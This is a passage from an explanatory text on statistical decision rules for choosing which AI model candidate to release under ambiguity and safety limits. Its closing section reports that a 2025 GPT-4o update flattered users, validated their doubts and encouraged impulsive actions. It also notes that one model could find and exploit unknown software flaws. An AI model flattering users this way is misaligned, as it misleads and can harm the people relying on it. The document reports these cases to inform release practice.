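This rule is the same as the LCB rule when α is 1, the plug-in rule when α is ½, and the UCB rule when α is 0. When c is 2, the developer releases A only if α is above 5/6. The extra weight does not help when Θ contains every conceivable state, because every candidate then has a best case of 100 and a worst case of 0.

### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, developed a rule for people who can say something about the probabilities but cannot settle on one distribution. The developer calculates each candidate's expected utility under every distribution P in a set C, keeps the lowest result, and releases the candidate for which that result is highest:

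V(i) = min over P in C of E_P[u(θᵢ)].

This is the robust-Bayesian rule if utility equals the true value and the distributions in C already take account of the scores. If C contains every distribution for Ellsberg's urn that gives red a probability of 1/3, the lowest chances of winning bets 1 to 4 are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the rule reproduces both of the usual preferences.

Suppose that B and C learned from practice tasks resembling the test, while A and D did not. The developer considers two scenarios. In the first, the test matches use, and the posterior means are those already calculated. In the second, the gap scenario, the test overstates B and C by 5 points each. Subtracting 5 points from C's score before shrinkage lowers its posterior mean by 59 per cent of 5 points, from 82.4 to 79.4. The same subtraction lowers B's posterior mean from 81.8 to 80.0.

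A developer who could give the gap scenario a single probability would release C if that probability was below 19 per cent, and A if it was higher. Suppose instead that the developer can say only that the probability lies between 0 and 30 per cent. C's lowest expected value is then 81.5, compared with 81.8 for A, so the developer releases A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also worked out which choices the formula can describe. Most of their axioms are standard, such as the one that requires a person to prefer an option that is at least as good in every state. Two others distinguish the theory from Savage's.

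Uncertainty aversion requires that a person who is indifferent between two options consider a random choice between them at least as good as either. Suppose candidate X has an expected value of 84 if the test matches use and 78 if it does not, while Y has 78 if the test matches use and 84 if it does not. Each has a worst case of 78. A service that sends each request to X or Y with equal probability has an expected value of 81 in both scenarios, so a cautious developer may strictly prefer it to either system alone.

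Certainty independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option not change their order, provided the third option's value is known and fixed. A developer who prefers A to C for all its users must therefore still prefer A if half of them will stay on the current system, whose value is known. Standard expected-utility theory requires this for any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler dropped that broader requirement because an uncertain third option can act as a hedge. If Y is the third option, for example, mixing it with X removes the uncertainty about the scenario, but mixing it with Y does not.

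Their theorem is that a person's choices satisfy the axioms exactly when the formula reproduces those choices for some utility function and some set C. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options. The rule is therefore coherent, and anyone who accepts the axioms must also accept the rule. The theorem does not prove that a rational person must accept the axioms.

It also does not determine which distributions belong in C. Etner and colleagues point out that the set is subjective and need not match the available information. If two people know the same facts about Ellsberg's urn, one could act on a wide range of probabilities and the other on a narrow one. The person with the narrow range might be more confident about the urn's contents or just less bothered by not knowing, and an observer could not tell which from their choices.

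### A graded alternative

When judging C, the maxmin rule treats a range of 0 to 30 per cent exactly as it would treat a known probability of 30 per cent. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that uses every scenario. Let vᵢⱼ be candidate i's expected utility in scenario j, and qⱼ the weight that the developer gives that scenario. The candidate's value is

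V(i) = Σⱼ qⱼ·ψ(vᵢⱼ),

where ψ is an increasing function. If ψ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If ψ flattens as it rises, a loss in a bad scenario counts for more than an equal gain in a good one.

Suppose the developer gives the gap scenario a weight of 10 per cent and uses ψ(v) = −exp(−a·v), where a larger a means more dislike of ambiguity. Converting V back into percentage points gives the guaranteed true value that the developer would consider as good as C:

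82.36 − (1/a)·ln(0.9 + 0.1·exp(2.95a)).

Here 2.95 is the difference between C's expected values in the two scenarios. A is worth 81.80 in both, because the gap does not affect it.

| Dislike of ambiguity, a | Value of C | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected value) | 82.07 | C |
| 0.2 | 81.97 | C |
| 0.5 | 81.78 | A |
| 1 | 81.33 | A |
| 5 | 79.87 | A |
| No limit (maxmin) | 79.41 | A |

The choice changes when a is about 0.47. If the gap scenario had a weight of 1 per cent, the choice would change when a is about 1.7. As a goes to infinity, however, any weight above zero gives 79.41, the result of applying maxmin to the two scenarios with no bounds on their probabilities.

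Unlike the exponential utility function used earlier to penalise risk, this curve applies only to uncertainty about which scenario holds.

The model separates beliefs, which the weights express, from attitudes, which ψ expresses. Klibanoff and colleagues regard this separation as one of the model's main advantages. Larry Epstein questioned it in 2010 using variations on Ellsberg's experiments, and *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that these variations pose no difficulty for the model. The more immediate problem for a developer is that the model needs a weight for the gap scenario, and that weight is the probability the developer could not supply.

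Thibault Gajdos and co-authors proposed a rule that needs only a range for the probability. As Etner and colleagues describe it, the rule gives weight α to the worst expected value over the range and weight 1 − α to the value at the centre. For a range of 0 to 30 per cent, C is worth 81.5 at worst and 81.9 at the centre, so the developer releases A if α is above about 0.27. The range can come from evidence, leaving α to express caution. But using the centre is still a choice, and the evidence for the range may not support it.

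### Is it rational to avoid ambiguity?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational means accepting behaviour that most economists would call absurd. Their earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), works through several examples, which carry over to the urn above.

A player who follows the maxmin rule prefers bet 4 (black or yellow) to bet 3 (red or yellow). Suppose someone offers to reveal, for free, whether the ball is yellow before the player chooses. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the player must choose between red and black. Updating every distribution in C gives red a chance between 1/3 and 1, and black a chance between 0 and 2/3. The rule now favours red, so the player ends up with bet 3, and a player who foresees this would rather not learn whether the ball is yellow.

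A player who does not foresee this switch can do even worse. They might pay a small fee for an arrangement that allows bet 4, then switch to red on learning that the ball is not yellow. They end up with bet 3 minus the fee, when they could have had bet 3 for free.

Sticking to the original plan avoids both problems but makes the choice depend on money already spent. Suppose the prize is $10, and yellow wins only if the player pays a fee in advance. If the fee is $3, the player pays it and plans to bet on black, but if the fee is $4, the player refuses and plans to bet on red. Once the player learns that the ball is not yellow, the remaining choice is the same in both cases, yet the plans require different bets.

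Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, agrees that paying the fee and ending up with bet 3 is irrational, but defends the player who refuses information. That player values the information itself but refuses it because receiving it removes the ability to commit to black. Siniscalchi notes that a theory cannot combine all three of these: unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, plans that people always want to carry out, and choices that ignore the past and anything that can no longer happen.

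A developer can sometimes make the commitment by recording, before a pilot, what it will release after each possible result. The conflict also arises only when the pilot gives partial information. In the choice between A and C, a free pilot that revealed which scenario held would raise the lowest expected value from 81.8 to 82.2, so a maxmin developer would want to run it. These examples all involve a sequence of choices, so they are a stronger argument against using maxmin to plan a series of tests than against using it for one final release.

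The main defence of ambiguity aversion is that using a single prior can mean assuming knowledge nobody has. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, imagine a health official deciding whether to give babies a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and may cause others, when both probabilities are unknown. They argue that the official would be irrational to pick numbers arbitrarily and act on them. Savage's axioms require only that beliefs be consistent with one another, so a person can satisfy them while remaining certain, whatever the evidence, that smoking is harmless.

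Gilboa and colleagues do not consider maxmin perfectly rational either, because it breaks the sure-thing principle. In their view, some decisions have no perfectly rational answer, and people must balance consistency against having good reasons for their beliefs. Two common approaches they mention are planning for the worst case and keeping to a default unless there is good reason to change. For a developer, the default would be the current system.

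Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that existing theories fail to show Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but argues that people facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices, even if these sometimes violate the usual consistency conditions.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiment as a sensible habit misapplied in the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, an opponent may have rigged the odds, so avoiding unknown odds is often wise. This explanation supports caution in some release decisions. If the team that built a candidate also chose its test, the team may have influenced, deliberately or not, the gap between the candidate's test results and its performance in use.

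### Who chooses the scenarios?

Every worst-case rule needs a list of scenarios, and which candidate wins can depend on that list. The table applies maxmin to the posterior means, starting with a scenario in which the test matches use and adding one scenario at a time. In each added scenario, the test overstates the performance of the named candidates by 5 points. The developer puts no limits on the scenarios' probabilities, so each figure is the candidate's lowest posterior mean across the scenarios included so far.

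| Scenarios admitted | A | B | C | D | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test matches use | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 80.1 | C |
| Also: overstates B and C | 81.8 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 | A |
| Also: overstates A | 77.3 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 | D |
| Also: overstates D | 77.3 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 79.5 | B |

Each candidate wins once. A's 1,476 items increase the effect of a gap rather than protecting against it, because the developer gives A's score 90 per cent weight. D's estimate hardly moves because it comes mostly from the prior, so it is only as reliable as the prior. The LCB rule with a 5-point allowance would still select A, because it subtracts the full 5 points from every candidate.

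Under maxmin, adding a scenario can lower a candidate's worst case but never raise it. Someone who wants to block a candidate therefore needs to add only one bad scenario, and the candidate's supporters cannot offset that scenario by adding favourable ones. Under the smooth model, a scenario with a small weight has a small effect unless the decision-maker strongly dislikes ambiguity, so people would argue about the weights instead.

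The developer's own staff are usually best placed to write the list, but they may also know which candidate each scenario would hurt. Agreeing on the list before anyone sees the scores would make it harder to tailor. Gilboa and colleagues demand that beliefs have reasons behind them, which suggests a further test. A developer who allows for a gap in B's score but not in A's should be able to point to a relevant difference, such as B's practice tasks. Such evidence can justify including a scenario, but it seldom shows whether the gap should be 5 points or 15.

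## What does a set of priors recommend?

Most of the posterior means calculated so far assume a prior mean of 80, but a developer may know only that similar candidates average between 77 and 80. The robust-Bayesian rule, or Γ-minimax, can use that range directly. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* places this rule between Bayesian rules, which do well on average, and minimax rules, which guard against the worst state however unlikely it is.

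### From one prior to all priors

Before any test, the rule matches the ordinary Bayesian rule if the set Γ holds a single prior, and maximin if Γ holds every prior on Θ. It matches maximin because the full set includes priors that put probability 1 on a single state. A candidate's expected value is an average over states, so it is lowest under the prior that puts probability 1 on the candidate's worst state.

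The set of all priors is useless after a test, because the developer learns nothing from the scores. A prior that assigns probability 1 to one state still does so after any scores that were possible in that state. As Lim and Park point out, updating every prior therefore leaves the set unchanged. A useful Γ has to exclude such extreme priors.

### Expected value or expected regret

Suppose Γ contains every normal prior with a standard deviation of 3 and a mean from 77 to 80. Under each prior, a candidate's regret is the highest posterior mean of any candidate minus its own.

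| Candidate | Posterior mean if prior mean is 77 | Posterior mean if prior mean is 80 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.5 | 81.8 | 0.56 |
| B | 79.9 | 81.8 | 1.62 |
| C | 81.1 | 82.4 | 0.37 |
| D | 77.5 | 80.1 | 4.01 |

Maximin over the priors selects A, which has the highest worst-case value, 81.5. Minimax regret selects C, which has the smallest worst-case regret, 0.37.

Each system's posterior mean rises with the prior mean, so its lowest value is always at a prior mean of 77. Maximin therefore makes the same choice as a Bayesian whose only prior has a mean of 77. C overtakes A at a prior mean of about 78.2, so maximin would select C if the bottom of the range were above that point.

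Minimax regret depends on both ends of the range. The difference between A and C changes by 0.31 points for each point of prior mean, so the larger possible regret is at the end further from 78.2, where the two tie. The top of the range is 1.8 points above 78.2 and the bottom is 1.2 below, so wrongly releasing A could lose more than wrongly releasing C. In this example, using the midpoint, 78.5, as the prior mean gives the same result.

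With a single prior, maximizing value and minimizing regret always lead to the same choice, because regret subtracts each candidate's value from the same benchmark. Lim and Park explain that with several priors the two criteria can lead to different choices, because the benchmark changes from one prior to the next.

The regret in the table is measured against the candidate that the developer would choose under each prior. This is the regret used in posterior regret Γ-minimax, the subject of *Intrinsic posterior regret gamma-minimax estimation for the exponential family of distributions* (2013). Lim and Park use a more demanding benchmark, the candidate that is truly best. With that benchmark, the largest expected regrets, computed by numerical integration, are 2.0 points for A and 1.4 for C, so C is still the recommended choice.

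Serving different candidates to different users can reduce the largest regret further. If 60 per cent of users get C and 40 per cent get A, the largest regret, as defined in the table, falls to 0.22 points. Splitting users does not improve the maximin result, because A alone is best under the prior mean of 77.

### How a losing candidate can change the choice

Minimax regret also works without priors. If each true value can lie anywhere within two standard errors of its score, the largest possible regret from releasing a candidate is the highest upper bound among the other candidates minus the released candidate's lower bound.

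| Candidate | Range of true values | Largest regret with all four | Largest regret without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 to 84 | 17 | 13 |
| B | 77 to 93 | 20 | 12 |
| C | 79 to 89 | 18 | 14 |
| D | 65 to 97 | 28 | – |

The developer releases A if D is available and B if it is not, even though it would never release D. When D is available, its upper bound of 97 is the benchmark for the other three, so the developer chooses A, which has the highest lower bound of the three. Without D, the benchmark for A and C is B's upper bound of 93, but the benchmark for B is only C's upper bound of 89.

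Minimax regret violates a principle that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maximin satisfies it, because a candidate's worst value does not depend on which other candidates are available. A developer using minimax regret should therefore decide which candidates it could actually release before calculating any regrets.

### Deciding before or after the scores

A developer can apply a worst-case criterion before or after testing. Before testing, it can choose a plan for what to release after each possible set of scores, and judge the plan by its worst average result over the priors in Γ. After testing, it can use the scores to update every prior and then look for the worst case.

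With a single prior, choosing a plan before the test leads to the same release as choosing a candidate after seeing the scores. A plan's expected value is an average over possible scores, so the best plan picks the candidate with the highest posterior mean for each set of scores. With several priors, judging by the worst case before the test and judging by it afterward can recommend different candidates. Before the test, a plan has one worst prior that applies to every possible set of scores, but after the test, the worst prior can depend on the scores.

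Maximin over the range from 77 to 80 happens to avoid the conflict, because 77 is the worst prior mean at both points. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* gives an example where the conflict does arise, adapted here to a release. A new system is equally likely to be better or worse than the current one, by between 1 and 3 points. The developer believes that the possible gain and loss balance, so the system's expected effect is zero under every prior in the set.

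Now suppose a test reveals whether the system is better or worse, but not by how much. The worst expected effect of releasing it is −3 after bad news and +1 after good news. A developer committed to releasing the system regardless would therefore value that commitment at zero before the test but at −1, on average, after it. The −1 comes from combining a 3-point loss after bad news with a 1-point gain after good news, a combination that every prior in the set rules out.

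Choosing a plan beforehand can also go wrong in another way. Lim and Park examine a minimax-regret plan that the economist Jörg Stoye derived in 2009 for choosing between two options. The plan requires no assumption about the two success rates, but it does require that a fair coin decide which option each observation tests. Applied to two candidate systems, it picks the one with more votes, where each pass is a vote for the candidate that attempted the item and each failure is a vote for the other.

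Suppose the first candidate passes 550 of 1,000 items and the second passes 99 of 100. The first gets 550 votes from its own passes and 1 from the second's failure, for a total of 551. The second gets 99 votes from its own passes and 450 from the first's failures, for a total of 549. The plan therefore releases the first candidate, even though its pass rate is 55 per cent and the second's is 99 per cent.

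Lim and Park prove that the worst-case priors behind this plan all assume the same difference between the candidates, about 2.3 percentage points in this case. The estimated difference is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. Few developers would follow the plan after seeing those results.

A fair coin would practically never produce a split of 1,000 to 100, but milder imbalances can cause the same problem. Lim and Park reanalysed an experiment with 500 men in Saudi Arabia, half of whom were told how many other men supported women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 uninformed men. Under the plan, this subgroup would not receive the information, although the benefit is significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test. Lim and Park found 18 overlapping subgroups in which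 the plan and the test conflict in this way at the 5 or 10 per cent level.

Opocher (2026) explains in *Producing Policy Recommendations* why a plan's guarantee allows such results. The guarantee covers the plan's average performance over repeated samples, not the recommendation from the sample actually observed. Opocher suggests recalculating the worst case over only the states that are still possible given the data.

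Plans can also be hard to compute. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding a good random mixture of plans from a fixed list. Each round finds the state where the current mixture does worst and moves weight towards plans that do better there. The method gets within ε of the best possible worst case in at most about 2M²·ln(I)/ε² rounds, where I is the number of plans and M is the largest possible loss. With ten plans, losses of up to 20 points and an ε of half a point, the limit is about 7,400 rounds.

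### What the 2026 papers propose

Lim and Park propose choosing a plan that the developer will still want to follow once it has the scores. The developer specifies how likely it thinks each set of scores is, and which beliefs it will consider after seeing each one, such as all the states in a confidence region. It then finds the plan's worst case after each set of scores and averages these worst cases using the probabilities of the scores. The best plan releases the candidate with the best worst case for whatever scores arrive, so the developer has no reason to depart from it. The probabilities of the scores affect the plan's value but not which candidate it releases.

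When the confidence interval for the difference between two candidates is symmetric, the regret version of this proposal releases the higher scorer, which is the 99 per cent candidate in the example above. With A, B, C and D, it can lead to the interval calculation in the last table, including its dependence on D.

Lim's *Partially Identified Ambiguity* is more restrictive. It treats the before-data criterion as the benchmark and argues for using the after-data Γ-minimax rule only if Γ meets two conditions. The priors in Γ may differ only about what the data cannot reveal, and the developer must allow every combination of those differing beliefs. The system with balanced gains and losses fails the second condition because the size of its possible loss was tied to the size of its possible gain.

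The range of prior means from 77 to 80 fails for a simpler reason. Its priors predict different scores, and the four actual scores are about 20 times as likely under a prior mean of 80 as under one of 77, if the true values are independent given the prior mean. Updating each prior separately discards this evidence. A developer who thought the two means equally likely before the test would now give 80 a probability of about 95 per cent and release C. To prefer A, it would need to have been about 97 per cent sure of 77 beforehand.

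This weakens the case for A considerably. A developer willing to put even rough probabilities on the prior mean can use the scores to settle most of the question. The worst case is more useful for questions on which the scores provide no evidence.

### A gap that more test items cannot close

Testing on more items does not remove systematic error. Let φᵢ = θᵢ + bᵢ be the score that candidate i would get on an unlimited number of items, where bᵢ is the systematic error. If the developer knows only that bᵢ is at most k points in either direction, θᵢ could be anywhere from φᵢ − k to φᵢ + k even after an unlimited test. Economists say that θᵢ is partially identified.

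A developer can use one prior for test performance and allow any gap within the limits. All the resulting priors predict the same scores, so this set meets the condition in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*. The paper proves that, under this condition, a more informative test is never worth less to a developer who uses the after-data rule, so the developer avoids the earlier problem of preferring not to receive free information.

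C's estimate depends on whether the prior describes test performance or performance in use. In the earlier gap scenario, the prior described use, so shrinkage offset part of the 5-point gap and C's posterior mean fell by only 3 points. A prior based on past candidates' test scores describes test performance, so C loses the full 5 points and falls to 77.4.

Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, combine the two kinds of uncertainty in two steps:

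1. For each possible test performance, find the largest regret over the gaps that the developer allows.
2. Average that regret over the posterior distribution of test performance, and choose the option with the lowest average.

Suppose A performs as well in use as on its test, while C's test may overstate its performance in use by anything from 0 to g points. C leads A by 0.56 points in expected test performance. This method recommends releasing C if g is below about 1.12 points, twice C's lead. Maximin subtracts all of g from C's expected test performance, so it recommends C only if g is below 0.56.

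A developer could instead put a single prior on the gap, but could never use the scores to correct it. If the developer assumed an average gap of 2 points for C and the real gap was zero, they would still subtract 2 points after a million items.

Christensen and colleagues use their method to decide whether to offer job training to young people in Germany, based on 14 trials mostly run in other settings. They limit how far the effect in Germany can differ from each trial's effect, and the limit is looser when the populations differ more. For some groups, the recommendation differs from that of a plug-in rule that treats the trial estimates as exact. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, derive similar after-data rules for setting interest rates when several causal models fit past data equally well.

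### When to release to only some users

*Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) sets out the simplest version of the problem. A decision maker compares a new option with a current one whose value is known. The measured gain d has a normally distributed error with known standard error s, and the true gain differs by at most k from the gain an unlimited test would measure. The decision maker chooses the share of people who get the new option so as to minimise the largest possible expected regret.

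If k is at most s·√(π/2), or about 1.25 standard errors, the best rule ignores the gap. It gives everyone the new option if the measured gain is positive and nobody if it is negative. If k is larger, many rules are equally good, and nearly all of them split people between the options. One gives the new option to a share of

Φ(d/√(2k²/π − s²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table applies this to a new system with a measured gain of 2 points and a gap of up to 5.

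| Standard error, in points | Share of users who get the new system |
|---|---|
| 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 0 | 69% |

As the test becomes more precise, the recommendation shifts from releasing one system to everyone towards splitting users between the systems. When the test is noisy, chance already varies which system is chosen. With a precise test, a system that scores higher but is actually worse would be chosen every time, and splitting users limits the harm.

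Testing eventually stops helping. Suppose an unlimited test finds a gain of exactly zero, but the true gain could be anything from −5 to 5 points. Releasing to everyone or to no one then risks a regret of up to 5 points, while releasing to half of the users risks up to 2.5. More test items cannot reduce either figure, because that requires evidence about the gap between the measured and true gains, such as a trial with real users.

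These results depend on a value for k, which has to come from outside the test. They also assume that the benefit is proportional to the share of users and that the developer can divide its users. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot release to only 72 per cent of its users, so it would have to use a lottery with a 72 per cent probability of release.

With a set of priors, too, the recommendation depends on whether the worst case is taken before or after seeing the data. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) compares the before-data and after-data regret rules for a decision maker who thinks the gain on an unlimited test is equally likely to be +m or −m. If m is 2, k is 5 and the standard error is 4, the before-data rule gives everyone the new system after a positive score and nobody after a negative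 one. The after-data rule gives it to 70 per cent of users after a positive score and 30 per cent after a negative one.

If the developer can split users, the two rules agree only when the gap is too small to turn a gain on the test into a loss in use. If the developer must release to everyone or nobody, both rules follow the sign of the score in this example, but they differ once the standard error falls below about 3.8 points. The analysis relies on normal errors and a symmetric problem, and Aradillas Fernández and colleagues do not recommend one rule over the other.

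Lim and Park's example with two studies makes a stronger case for waiting. Suppose a developer tests one system in two ways, each with a standard error of 1 point. The first test can differ from actual use by up to 2 points and the second by up to 1. The minimax-regret plan uses only the second test, because it is closer to actual use.

If the first test then shows a gain of 5 points and the second a loss of 0.05, the plan rejects the system. Yet the first test still indicates a gain of about 1 point after subtracting 1.96 standard errors and the full 2-point gap. Lim and Park's after-data rule combines the ranges from both tests, which puts the true gain between 1.0 and 2.9 points, so it releases the system.

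## How should a safety limit enter the choice?

In the example so far, harm only lowers a candidate's value, and a useful enough candidate could make up for that. Many developers promise a stricter rule, under which they exclude any candidate that is too dangerous, however useful it is, and choose among the rest.

### Trade-offs and limits

Let uᵢ be candidate i's expected usefulness and hᵢ its rate of serious failures, such as deleting a customer's files. Under a trade-off, the developer releases the candidate with the highest

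uᵢ − λ·hᵢ,

where λ is how many points of usefulness it would give up to avoid one percentage point of failures. Under a limit L, it releases the candidate with the highest uᵢ among those with hᵢ ≤ L. If none qualifies, it releases none and keeps the current system.

Suppose the developer knows that A fails 0.1 per cent of the time and C fails 0.6 per cent. C's expected value is 0.56 points higher than A's, so the trade-off favours C if λ is below about 1.1. A limit of 0.5 per cent excludes C, so the developer chooses A. If C's expected value rose to 95, the trade-off would favour C for any λ below about 26, but the limit would still exclude it.

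A candidate that wins under a trade-off would also win under a limit set at its own failure rate, because any candidate that was more useful and no more dangerous would have beaten it in the trade-off too. The reverse is not true. Suppose three systems have usefulness scores of 78, 80 and 90, and failure rates of 0, 0.4 and 0.6 per cent. A limit of 0.5 per cent selects the second, but no value of λ does, because the second beats the first only if λ is below 5 and the third only if λ is above 50.

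That choice is hard to defend as a way of weighing usefulness against failures. The developer accepts a failure rate of 0.4 per cent to gain 2 points, then gives up 10 points to avoid a further 0.2 per cent. A trade-off avoids this inconsistency but needs a value for λ, and the people harmed by the failures may not accept the developer's value. With a limit, outsiders can check compliance without agreeing on how much usefulness a failure is worth. The developer can also use both, applying the limit first and then λ to the candidates that pass.

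### Who has to prove what?

In practice the developer sees only the failures in a test, which may not settle whether the true rate is above the limit. It can then use one of two rules:

- Release only if the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is below the limit.
- Block only if the lower confidence bound is above the limit.

The first rule allows release only if the candidate is shown to be safe enough, whereas the second allows it unless the candidate is shown not to be. Under the first rule, uncertainty about harm counts against a candidate, much as uncertainty about value does under the LCB rule.

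Suppose a candidate fails 2 of 1,000 tests and the limit is 0.5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.63 per cent, the failure rate at which two or fewer failures would occur only 5 per cent of the time. The corresponding lower bound is about 0.04 per cent. The first rule blocks the candidate because the upper bound is above the limit, and the second allows its release because the lower bound is below the limit.

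With 1,000 tests, the first rule allows at most one failure and the second allows up to nine. The table shows how often each would release a system.

| True failure rate | Released if safety needs proof | Released if danger needs proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 97% |
| 1% | under 0.1% | 46% |
| 2% | under 0.1% | 0.5% |

The first rule has a 59 per cent chance of blocking a system whose failure rate is less than half the permitted rate. The second rule releases a system with twice the permitted rate almost half the time, and it always releases an untested system, because the lower bound is zero. More testing reduces the disagreement between the rules. With 4 failures in 2,000 tests, the upper bound is 0.46 per cent and both rules release the candidate.

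The right rule depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly releasing a system is K times as bad as wrongly blocking it, the developer should release when the probability that the failure rate exceeds the limit is below 1/(1 + K). If the developer considered every failure rate equally likely before the test, that probability would be about 12 per cent after 2 failures in 1,000, and the developer should release if K is below about 7. On the same assumption, the first rule roughly corresponds to a K of 19 and the second to a K of 1/19, so the second makes sense only when blocking a good system is much worse than releasing a bad one. That is unlikely if the failures do lasting damage.

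### What proof costs

A candidate with a true failure rate of h has a (1 − h)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests without a failure. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for h gives an upper bound of about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 47,000 tests.

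The four candidates have had far less testing than that. Suppose each gave some wrong answers but had no serious failures on the items it attempted. The last column adjusts for testing four candidates, using a method explained below.

| Candidate | Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Bound adjusted for four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,476 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| B | 80 | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| C | 215 | 1.4% | 2.0% |
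| D | 24 | 11.7% | 16.7% |

If the limit is 0.5 per cent and a system must be shown to be safe before release, only A passes, so the developer releases A. If a system is blocked only when it is shown to be unsafe, all four pass and the developer releases C, which has the highest posterior mean. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, the stricter rule blocks all four and the developer keeps the current system.

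A demanding test can also reject systems that meet the safety limit. If the limit is one serious failure in 10,000 uses and the developer requires 30,000 tests without a failure, a system that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. A system that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 per cent chance. A system that passes may still fail many times if it is heavily used. At the permitted rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would have about 100 serious failures daily.

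These figures also assume that the tests resemble actual use and are independent, which many variations on a few scenarios would not be.

### Screening several candidates

Suppose ten candidates each have a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 uses, and the developer tests each one 30,000 times. Each has a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures. If their failures are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one candidate will show none and so appear to have proved that its rate is below 1 in 10,000.

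The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent error allowance by ten, which leaves 0.5 per cent for each candidate. Since −ln(0.005) is about 5.3, each candidate needs about 53,000 clean tests, and all ten need about 530,000. The chance of wrongly passing at least one candidate is then at most 5 per cent, even if the candidates share test items, and however the developer chooses among those that pass.

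Two other procedures need fewer tests. In the first, the developer uses the usefulness scores to pick one candidate and tests only that one for safety, which takes 30,000 clean tests. If that candidate fails, testing the second choice without a correction would raise the risk of error.

Alternatively, the developer can order the candidates before the safety tests, for instance from the strictest safety filter to the loosest. It tests each in turn at the full 5 per cent level, stops at the first that fails, and releases the most useful of those that passed. An unsafe candidate can pass only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent.

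These methods need a limit set in advance. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) considers a developer who instead wants to compare candidates at many possible limits, such as different maximum response times. The developer first uses test results to choose a shortlist, which makes ordinary error ranges for the shortlisted candidates too narrow.

The developer can use some of the results to draw up the shortlist and the rest to calculate the ranges, or use all of them for both and widen the ranges. The second method widens the ranges using e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid after this kind of selection. Both methods can ensure that, on average, no more than 5 per cent of shortlisted candidates have ranges that miss the true value.

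Farzaneh and Simeone also work out when reusing the results gives narrower ranges than splitting them. By their formula, if the developer shortlists one candidate out of ten, reuse gives narrower ranges only if splitting would leave less than about 40 per cent of the results for calculating them. With 1,000 results per candidate, the ranges extend about 6 points either side with an even split and 7 with reuse. These ranges could help a developer compare response times, but they are much too wide to check a failure limit of 0.5 per cent. The exact calculation from the number of failures works better for that.

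Leaving the limit open until the results are in also lets a developer set it just above the failure rate of the candidate it already prefers, and no statistical correction removes this risk.

### How developers apply limits

Published safety policies usually set limits. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a practice in which developers set risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause development or deployment if the required safeguards are missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development in such cases.

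OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The rule makes no exception for very useful models, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group's site.

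OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what can happen when a concern cannot block a release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well on offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company released the update based on the users' response.

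OpenAI's updated model also validated users' doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release, and called the launch a mistake. Its safety tests could already block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let deception, unreliability and personality problems block a launch. It also committed to acting on testers' impressions even when the metrics looked good. These changes put some of the burden of proof on those who want to release a model, although OpenAI did not specify how much doubt would be enough to block a launch.

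Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview even though its formal policy did not require this. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for this reason, Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. It judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low, and according to a footnote, the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments.

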